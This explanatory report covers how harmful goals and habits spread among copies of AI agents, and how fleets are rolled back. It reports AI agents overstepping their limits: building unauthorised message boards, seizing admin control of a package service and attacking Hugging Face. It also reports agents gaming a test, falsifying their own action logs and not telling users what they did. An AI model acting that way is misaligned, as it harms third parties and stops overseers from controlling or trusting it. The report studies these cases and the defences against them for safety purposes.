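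How a team divided the work had a larger effect. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser requests when it worked alone and 31% when a coordinator split the work among four specialists with private memories. A specialist told only to click a button is unlikely to recognise the purpose of the request. Companies would miss this if they tested only the model alone, or if they measured only performance on harmless tasks, where the specialist team did slightly better than the single agent.

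### Goals left for later agents

In the experiments so far, the agents spread content that somebody outside the group had introduced. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent with a bad goal it can't yet act on would leave that goal for a later agent that can. They built 20 scenarios and ran them with 11 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

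Each test has two sessions. In the first, the researchers give an agent an ordinary task and instructions that contain a bad goal, but withhold something it needs to achieve that goal. In the second, an agent with normal instructions and an unrelated task starts work with the first agent's notes in its context, and this time the harmful action is possible. In one scenario, the first agent believes a folder is dangerous but lacks permission to delete it, and leaves a note. A later agent, asked only to save some code changes, reads the note and deletes the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

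A run counted as a success only if the first agent passed on the goal and the later agent carried out the action. This happened in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18% when the instructions described only what the agent valued, without mentioning the action or the memory. It never happened when the first agent had normal instructions. The 58% is an average across models, which ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 isn't in these averages because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios.

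Notes from one model also influenced another. In a scenario about copying a model's weights to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on a goal left by an earlier session of the same model in 1 of 8 runs, and on a goal left by GPT-5 Mini in 5 of 8. The stronger model was less likely to write such a note than to follow one, so replacing an agent's model with a better one doesn't make the agent's old memory safe.

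Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two to see whether the goals would fade. In eight tests the memory grew substantially during those sessions, and in five of them the later agent still acted on the note about as often as at the start. The three goals that faded were the most harmful. In one case an intervening agent recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning into the memory, and later agents heeded it. So a shared memory can also spread a correction if a copy notices the problem.

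Later agents attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs where it was possible and in 32% of runs where it was blocked or out of place. A monitor could catch those premature attempts. But in 53% of the successful runs, the agent didn't tell the user in its reply what it had done.

The installer workaround could persist in the same way without any bad goal. The agent that recorded it was trying to help, and the next agent would have even less reason to doubt the note.

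### From simulations to deployed agents

None of these rates estimates how often harmful spread happens in practice. Das and colleagues used an automated search to find instructions that would produce the behaviour, and they arranged for the later agent to have the opportunity for it. They present their results only as evidence that the behaviour can occur. They also induced the bad goals with written instructions, and the results might differ for goals that a model acquired during training.

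The epidemic model assumes that any agent can meet any other, but a company's agents mostly work in fixed groups. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved their experiment to a simulated social network, the same methods failed to produce an idea that kept spreading. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the content. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at this kind of spread but no evidence that any had been very successful.

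The simulations also omit some dangers. Most gave agents a few fixed channels, but real agents may find others. METR (2026), for example, investigated OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board. An attacker could also keep adapting a message after seeing where it failed. Most simulations also leave out the people who read logs and stop agents, who could make the real rate of spread much lower, but only if someone is monitoring the agents.

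### Defences and their measured effect

The simplest defence is a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph describing ideas that promote their own spread to agents' standing instructions. This blocked almost all such ideas, even when the researchers developed new messages specifically to defeat it. Many of the warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the idea. In the epidemic model, the warning lowers β and raises γ. It is less likely to help against the installer workaround, which contains no request to pass it on.

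Screening notes before they enter a store helps only partly. Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note and reject any that looked malicious. On 156 combinations of model and scenario, this reduced successful runs from 71% to 34%. Across all the fully tested models, success fell from 48% to 14% for openly harmful goals, but only from 68% to 40% for milder ones. The milder notes read like ordinary policies or lessons, and the screening model saw only their text. A note saying that the build works with certificate checks turned off, for example, would be hard to reject from its text alone.

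Removing the memory tool lowered the rate on the same 156 combinations to 11%. In 74% of sessions, agents wrote their goal to an ordinary file instead, and the rate fell mainly because later agents had to come across the file and open it. Gemini 3.1 Pro left such files in all 20 scenarios, but later agents acted on them in only 6. Das and colleagues think a better defence, which they didn't test, would check just before an agent acts whether its current task justifies the action.

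Access limits work only if every route into the store enforces them. When Margalit and colleagues first tested MemClaw, an agent without permission could open another group's entry if it had the entry's identifier, because the program checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. After a fix, all 36 attempts by such agents failed, and all 36 by agents with permission succeeded. Search was harder to secure. In one test it returned entries it should have withheld in 72 of 164 cases, although another test with 80 searches from outside a group found no leaks.

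**Provenance**, a record of who wrote an entry and what it drew on, helps investigators trace spread but doesn't prevent it. Margalit and colleagues built 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before, and could trace every chain back to its origin with the correct author at each step. Each step took about 0.3 seconds. That makes it practical to find the agent that first recorded a workaround, but tracing may be harder outside these tidy test chains, because an agent that reads an entry and later writes a similar one in its own words may not record the connection.

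A memory store can also reject corrections. MemClaw marks an entry as outdated when a newer one contradicts it, and this worked in all 90 tests in which it accepted both entries. But its duplicate filter had already rejected 206 of the 400 entries submitted. Some were exact repeats that the test had generated. Others may have been real contradictions, since such a filter rates two sentences that differ in one word as almost the same. For example, it could discard the correction "turn on certificate checks" as a duplicate of the mistaken entry "turn off certificate checks".

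Deleting an entry is less effective once agents have built on it. In an experiment described by Lin and colleagues, an agent repeatedly turned its experience into new skills, some of them derived from harmful earlier ones. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. The researchers could remove the derived skills only because they had a complete record of which skills came from which.

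## Investigations of OpenAI agents that shared discoveries in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws and had intended each to work alone, but they found a place to leave each other messages and pooled what they learned. The agents made this channel themselves and no outsider planted anything in it, whereas in most of the experiments on how harmful content spreads through messages and memory, researchers built the channel and supplied the content.

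Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs the events from the company's own systems. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and studied the agents' written reasoning.

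### Notes left in a package service

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what a program can reach. They installed software from Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. Many of them had the same login, which let them write files as well as fetch them. This made Artifactory a shared file store, although nobody had set it up as one.

On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. While looking for another way to get them, it happened to write a file to Artifactory. On 12 May, a different agent needed a protein database that it couldn't get, and it deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. The shared login already let them do this without breaking into anything.

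By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on what other agents had posted on an improvised message board. An internal team noticed an agent using the board around that time. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks each requiring the agent to exploit a particular software flaw, gained administrator control of Artifactory. Responders found the board after an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

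The agents' traffic eventually overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt version online, without the shared login and with the known weaknesses blocked. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch erased every message on the old board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incidents still didn't know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the takeover as a software security fault, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

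### A new board on 8 July

The first agents in METR's data started running at about 21:00 on 7 July. OpenAI's timeline shows agents writing messages to the rebuilt Artifactory by 16:01 the next day, 19 hours later. They had found a different part of the service that could store text.

At about 23:00 on 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the board that most agents came to use. It had concluded that the task was impossible, noticed that many other agents were using the same service, and posted a few words asking for ideas. It didn't know about the board that other agents had started hours earlier.

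Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, even with very little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents ran the same or similar models and were working on similar tasks. This is some evidence for Sotala's 2012 prediction that copies would misunderstand each other less than people do, though the investigators didn't measure how often agents misunderstood messages.

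### What training had already put into the weights

The agents that built the July board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI reviewed its past training and found rare cases in which agents had learned to work together through improvised channels and training had reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that this reinforcement "likely" made the idea of an unofficial message board more obvious to the agents in July.

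If that is right, wiping Artifactory could not have been enough, because training had already turned what some agents did in May and June into a habit that every later copy had from the start, even if it had never read a note. The rebuild cleared the saved messages but did not change the weights.

The weights seem to have passed on a general tendency more than a particular trick, and the same could happen with the installer workaround. The July agents couldn't return to the old board, so they looked for somewhere else to write. OpenAI blocked the old method on 6 July, but blocking a method doesn't remove a tendency to look for a new one.

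OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its evidence is indirect. The clearest test would be to give the same tasks to a checkpoint from before the first board existed and see whether its agents also built one. OpenAI reports no such comparison. In the reasoning excerpts that Wijk and colleagues reproduce, the founder appears to work out the idea for itself, although a trained habit could produce similar reasoning.

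Agents from another company have also made a shared board. According to the law firm Steptoe, separate agents in cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute turned a public GitHub repository into one, and later agents used the instructions and files they found there. Most of these agents ran Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the behaviour can arise without any exposure to OpenAI's first board. OpenAI believes the behaviour began because it rewards models for working together through an official collaboration tool, and the models then try to collaborate even when the tool is switched off. A developer that removed every trace of the May notes from its training data might therefore still have agents that leave notes.

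### More than fifty agents within hours

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

The number of agents posting rose by less than half in the second three-hour period, which fits a shared store better than an epidemic, where the number would double steadily. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched new batches of tests.

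The 1,200 agents that took part were well under a tenth of the total, since OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands. They used the board mainly to help each other. Excluding files, Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and about 19,000 that asked questions or made requests.

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and far more of its computing budget left. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer skipped work that the notes showed was already done and began assigning jobs to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

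The agents also developed ways to organise the board, which show how hard it can be to tell whether an idea spread or was discovered independently. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. Five hours later, a second agent independently had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at another agent's inbox and decided to make one like it. Judging by the number of mailboxes alone, the first agent's idea would have seemed to have spread. Wijk and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

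### How the attack on Hugging Face spread

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold information about their tests. The attack depended on a few discoveries that individual agents posted and others built on. The times are in UTC.

| Time | What one agent did | What other agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | Suggested looking for Hugging Face login details | Some began to search |
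| 10 July, 09:41 | Found 14 working credentials that people had exposed online, and posted them | Requested private datasets and tried to open accounts |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data | Reproduced the method and posted it; hundreds changed projects |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran a command on a production server | Divided up the work and moved further into the company's systems |

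According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. This shows how quickly a group can change direction when its members run nearly the same model and face the same problem. The rate doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents in general, since these had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating.

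The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about how the test would be scored or access to the scoring system, but only 25 as acting on an assignment and 21 as mentioning helping other agents. The investigators didn't check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents didn't need persuading, because nearly all of them saw the same discovery as useful.

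Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible, adding, "peers doing it. We should continue." In their search, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did so. Messages on the board did occasionally lead agents to hold back. One agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

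Other discoveries spread much less. Some agents developed a way to falsify parts of the record of their own actions and shared the tools. At least 96 agents, about 7% of those whose transcripts the investigators had, used such a method, and every case the investigators found was a small test. A mistake in using these methods could end an agent's run, and the board contained warnings about this.

### An error that the board did not correct

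Most of this effort was due to a mistaken belief. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out answers that would have passed the test. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they believed a second check would examine how they had got the answers and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

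The founder passed the belief on in its notes, and its successor organised large projects around it. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to satisfy or cheat a check that didn't exist, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents using the same board also corrected other errors quickly. Their environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and early on they blamed a shortage of memory. Other agents then reported restarts when memory was plentiful, and the theory lost support. When one agent deliberately tried to cause a restart and never came back, others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

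The difference probably comes from what the agents could observe. They saw restarts happen and could still post to the board afterwards. But an agent learned nothing about its score before it finished, and by then it could no longer post. Pooling information helps copies correct a mistake only if evidence of the mistake reaches the pool. Otherwise the copies may repeat the mistake to each other, and newcomers may take the repetition as confirmation.

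### What survived resets and shutdowns

When an agent's environment restarted, its memory went back to an earlier state, but its posts stayed on the board. One agent found messages under its own name that it didn't remember sending. Some agents began saving notes to the board so they could recover them after a restart. Resetting an agent therefore contains it only if the reset also covers everything it has written elsewhere.

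Ending an agent's run also had a limited effect. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators' AI analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Activity fell, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. But the board remained, and a later group of agents found it and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had devised to prevent impersonation.

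OpenAI describes a more serious example from 19 July. Agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents had taken no part in the original work and their model had different weights, but the stored files let them use the discovery after the agents that made it had stopped.

Alerts about the activity on 19 July finally led OpenAI to discover the whole operation. Over the following hours its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, and this time it had also locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and running models derived from the one behind the attack. On 29 July it found another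 checkpoint from the same family still running and shut it down.

### The German wiki

Other OpenAI agents had meanwhile been sharing answers on a public website. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their investigation on 4 September as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Willison (2026) summarises in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents were doing timed research tasks and were supposed to read the web without posting to it, but they found they could edit DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers.

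The agents began posting links there on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. One agent noticed a pattern in the moderator's deletions, made a backup page that was likely to last longer, and told others where to find it. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. The investigators' summary, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), dates the fall in activity to a day after OpenAI found out.

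The investigators reconstructed about 18,000 posts. According to TechSpot, their published data contain 14,666 edits under 3,103 names. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 names. The agents chose their own names, so neither figure is a reliable count of agents.

Agents went through the same questions at different times, so those that were behind could look up answers that others had already posted and reply almost instantly. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes a post in which one agent warned others that a session would end as soon as the agent gave its final answer, and told them to publish their results first.

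On 20 June, an agent posted a technique for getting around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. That is about a twentieth of the five hours Cursor takes to update its weights. But this is a single case, and the evidence that the technique worked is the second agent's report. It doesn't show how long discoveries typically took to spread, or how many agents read the post and failed to make the technique work.

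Von Arx and colleagues had less evidence than METR because they had only the agents' posts, without their reasoning. They attributed the activity to OpenAI based on the agents' names and the origin of the traffic. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI says the incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI also objected to calling the activity hacking and had not seen the investigators' report before publication.

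Nobody has established how so many agents came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have put knowledge of the wiki into the weights, so new agents could go to it without having to discover it. He presents this as speculation and would like OpenAI to confirm or deny it. He also notes that the agents searched for examples of the kind of wiki they could edit. A simpler explanation may therefore be that copies with the same weights ran similar searches and reached the same site independently.

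*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found traces of agents on at least a dozen sites besides the wiki, from both before and after the period covered by the first investigation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers still finding new ones on 10 September. This makes cleaning up harder, because OpenAI can erase information stored on its own computers but must ask the sites' owners to delete pages from theirs. Agents with web access might also come across the old posts later.

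### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI set up the July tests in a way that made trouble more likely. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

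OpenAI had also trained the main research model to be unusually persistent, and it gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can use. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. About 95% of the participants ran the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards in its public version.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce such attacks more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

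These results are a good reason not to assume that ordinary customers' agents behave like the ones in July. But they come from OpenAI's own early experiments, and the 100-fold figure is for attacks on infrastructure, not for leaving messages. A large fleet could also still contain some attackers. Suppose that, without safeguards, one agent in 20 would attack something outside its task. In a fleet of 20,000, that would be 1,000 agents, and a 100-fold reduction would leave 10. If those 10 can post their discoveries where the rest will read them, the danger depends on how the rest respond. Safeguards should make the others less likely to join in, but OpenAI's figure doesn't separate the rate at which agents start attacks from the rate at which they join them.

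OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning would have helped only if the team had then stopped the tests, and in June responders traced an alert to the message board but let the agents continue.

### What the investigators could not establish

METR's account is independent but narrow in scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so they can't confirm OpenAI's explanation that a habit persisted in the weights. They also didn't assess the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned fixes. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but no other payment, and it could remove confidential information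 from the report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

An earlier draft relied on about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that created them and linked six more to a likely author. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of activity on the main board.

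Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people couldn't read them all. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the participants had also run. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysts were lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if they were. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motives and teamwork, which depend much more on the analysts' judgement.

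It is also unclear how much the coordination helped, because no comparison group of isolated agents had the same total budget. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found the general way to cheat that they were looking for, and some of their projects may have distracted them from better ones. They overwrote each other's work, argued and followed false predictions. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments required one agent to risk its own run while others watched for the result.

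Individual transfers of information through the board are easier to demonstrate than the board's overall value. In one case documented by OpenAI, a GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

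## The record of containment, rollback and recall

After OpenAI rebuilt the service that had held its agents' first message board, the agents were leaving each other messages again within a day. Companies have had more success with faults in software they control completely. OpenAI once replaced a faulty version of ChatGPT's model in about 24 hours, and the robotaxi company Waymo has restricted nearly 4,000 cars on the day of an incident. Companies often took longer to notice a fault and decide what to do about it than to reverse it. A fault is much harder to reverse once it has spread to saved notes, training data or other people's computers.

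### Exposure before a reversal

A fault in a shared model affects every copy's work until somebody reverses it. The number of actions the copies take in the meantime is

exposure = copies × actions per hour × hours until reversal.

Suppose 100,000 copies of a coding agent each take 20 actions an hour, and the developer takes five hours to reverse a bad update. In that time, the copies take 100,000 × 20 × 5 = 10 million actions under the faulty update. Cursor takes about five hours to produce a new checkpoint, so a company at that pace could add another 10 million such actions by waiting for its next regular update.

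Most of those actions may be harmless. If the fault affects one action in 10,000, the 10 million actions include about 1,000 bad ones. A single agent would make such a mistake about once in 500 hours of work, while the fleet would make 200 an hour. A large fleet therefore does more damage per hour but also gives its developer far more chances to notice the fault. Those chances help only if the developer can recognize the mistakes, and with the installer workaround, all 200 would look like successful builds.

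The formula assumes that every copy gets the fault at once and loses it at once, but companies usually release and withdraw updates gradually. If the release takes R hours at a steady rate, the fault is everywhere for F hours, and the rollback takes B hours, the effective time is

R/2 + F + B/2.

A developer can reduce exposure by giving an update to a few copies first. If each copy takes 20 actions an hour and a fault goes unnoticed for 48 hours, 100,000 copies will take 96 million actions, while a trial group of 1% will take 960,000. A trial helps only if it reveals the fault, and OpenAI's trial in April 2025 made a faulty update look good.

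### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million, though not all of them would have used this model.

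OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Training on users' ratings was a form of pooling, since ratings from many conversations helped change the weights every copy used.

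Several expert testers warned OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically identified sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

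Cursor's developers argue that live training makes bad habits easier to catch, because real users complain when a model cheats them. The GPT-4o case shows a limit to that argument, because users' ratings probably helped cause the fault and users in the trial didn't expose it. Feedback and other signs made the problem clear only after the full release.

OpenAI monitored the new version for two days and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The release had also taken a day, and the new version ran at full scale for roughly three days in between. Ignoring the change of instructions, the exposure was equivalent to about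 four days at full scale, and the rollback accounted for about half a day of that.

The rollback restored the old weights but could not undo decisions that people had already made on the model's advice. It also would not have changed anything saved in users' memories during those days. OpenAI had seen cases in which stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention reviewing the memories saved while the faulty version was running.

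OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing the research models behind the Hugging Face attack than it had with GPT-4o, where it only had to replace one known version in one service. This time it had to find every related checkpoint. One of the models was still running days after OpenAI had reported them all shut down, which suggests that the company lacked a complete list.

### Waymo's fleet-wide fixes

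Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its filings give dates for each stage of a response, which AI developers seldom publish. In US car regulation, a "recall" is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, and the cars can often stay on the road. Most of Waymo's recalls therefore contain or repair a defect rather than take a system out of use everywhere.

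The filings show how companies correct a fault in shared software, but they aren't evidence of cars learning from each other. All of Waymo's driverless cars run closely related versions of its driving system, and in each filing the estimated share of covered cars with the defect is 100%.

| Fault | Cars covered | First limits on driving | New software on every car | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
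| Passing stopped school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | None listed | 56 days after the first known case | More violations, now under investigation |
| Entering flooded roads, April 2026 | 3,791 | Same day | No final fix when Waymo filed | Limits used as an interim remedy |
| Entering freeway construction zones, May 2026 | 3,871 | Next day | 42 days after seven cars entered closed lanes | Similar incidents from October |
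| Driving in closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway driving stopped nationwide | No fix by 30 November | Cars still off freeways on that date |

The school bus fault came from an August 2025 improvement to how Waymo's software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a separate feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the change the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing.

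Waymo released the new version widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it on all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The installation took only 12 of the 56 days between the first known case and the last car's update. Waymo didn't decide to file a recall until 2 December, after every car had the fix.

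Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the school bus violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was installed on every car. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The later violations may have had other causes, which the inquiry is meant to establish.

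With flooded roads, Waymo acted in the opposite order, containing the fault before it had a permanent fix. On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather rules for the whole fleet the same day, to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. Four days later Waymo decided to conduct a recall. A letter from NHTSA listed the remedy as "currently under development" and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

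The freeway problems began in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Waymo limited freeway driving while it improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. This was a correlated failure in shared software, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

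Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It started installing new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car then briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips across the country.

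Waymo filed its new freeway recall on 19 November while it was still working on the fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The same day, after a collision, Waymo filed another recall to improve how its cars follow police hand signals. It had finished installing that fix on 6 November.

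It is unclear whether the June repair failed or the autumn incidents had a different cause. Either way, within about a day Waymo could restrict where its cars drove, while the repairs took weeks and may not have lasted. Operators of coding agents could similarly immediately block every agent from changing the installer's security settings, and work out later how to train the agents not to try.

### The CrowdStrike outage

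Waymo could correct its cars remotely because they still worked. Remote repair was harder after the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024, because the update crashed the computers that needed the correction. The case didn't involve an AI model, but it shows how fast a central update can spread a fault and how long the repair can take.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on its customers' computers and downloads updates automatically. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, the company released a configuration file that made the program read outside its allotted memory and crash Windows. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March.

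By then the file had crashed an estimated 8.5 million machines, an average of about 109,000 for every minute it was available. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't downloaded it, but many others were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting, and couldn't reliably stay running long enough to receive a correction. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) puts the number of Windows machines in contact with the company on 29 July, ten days after the update, at about 99% of the number before it. The company distributed the faulty file for 78 minutes, but many customers' computers took longer than that to recover.

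Users didn't have to repair anything in GPT-4o's case because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. Agents installed on customers' machines are more like CrowdStrike's software. If an update stopped them from starting or from accepting later updates, releasing a corrected version in five hours would help little. The program that installs updates should therefore be able to restore an earlier version without the agent's help.

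### What a full recall has to reach

A company that wants to recall the installer workaround from every place it has reached first has to stop any agent in the middle of a long task, or clear its context and caches. Cars, robots and customers' computers may also be offline when the correction goes out.

The company then has to find the affected weights. If Cursor discovered a week after an update that Composer had learned a bad habit from it, there could already be about 33 more checkpoints. Rolling back to the last clean version would discard a week of improvements. To keep them, Cursor would have to retrain from that version without the records that taught the habit. It would also need a list of all models trained from any affected checkpoint, including experimental ones.

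The company also has to remove the entry and any summaries made from it from shared stores. Searching the training data for the installer setting would miss hidden traits, so the company would have to exclude everything the affected versions wrote.

Finally, some of the results are outside the company's control. Agents may have saved the setting in thousands of customers' build files, posted it on public websites or supplied text that other developers used for training. The company can warn the customers, website owners and developers, but it usually can't make the changes for them.

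A recall that is likely to succeed in each of these places can still leave something behind. As an invented example, if the company had a 95% chance of clearing each of the five, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 77% chance of clearing them all. This matters because one surviving entry in a busy store can reach many copies again.

### Whether models can unlearn

Unlearning would avoid many of the drawbacks of a rollback. The developer trains the current model a little further, aiming to remove one piece of knowledge or one ability and leave everything else alone. But if the model then fails a test of that knowledge, the information may be gone from the weights, or the model may have learned not to use it.

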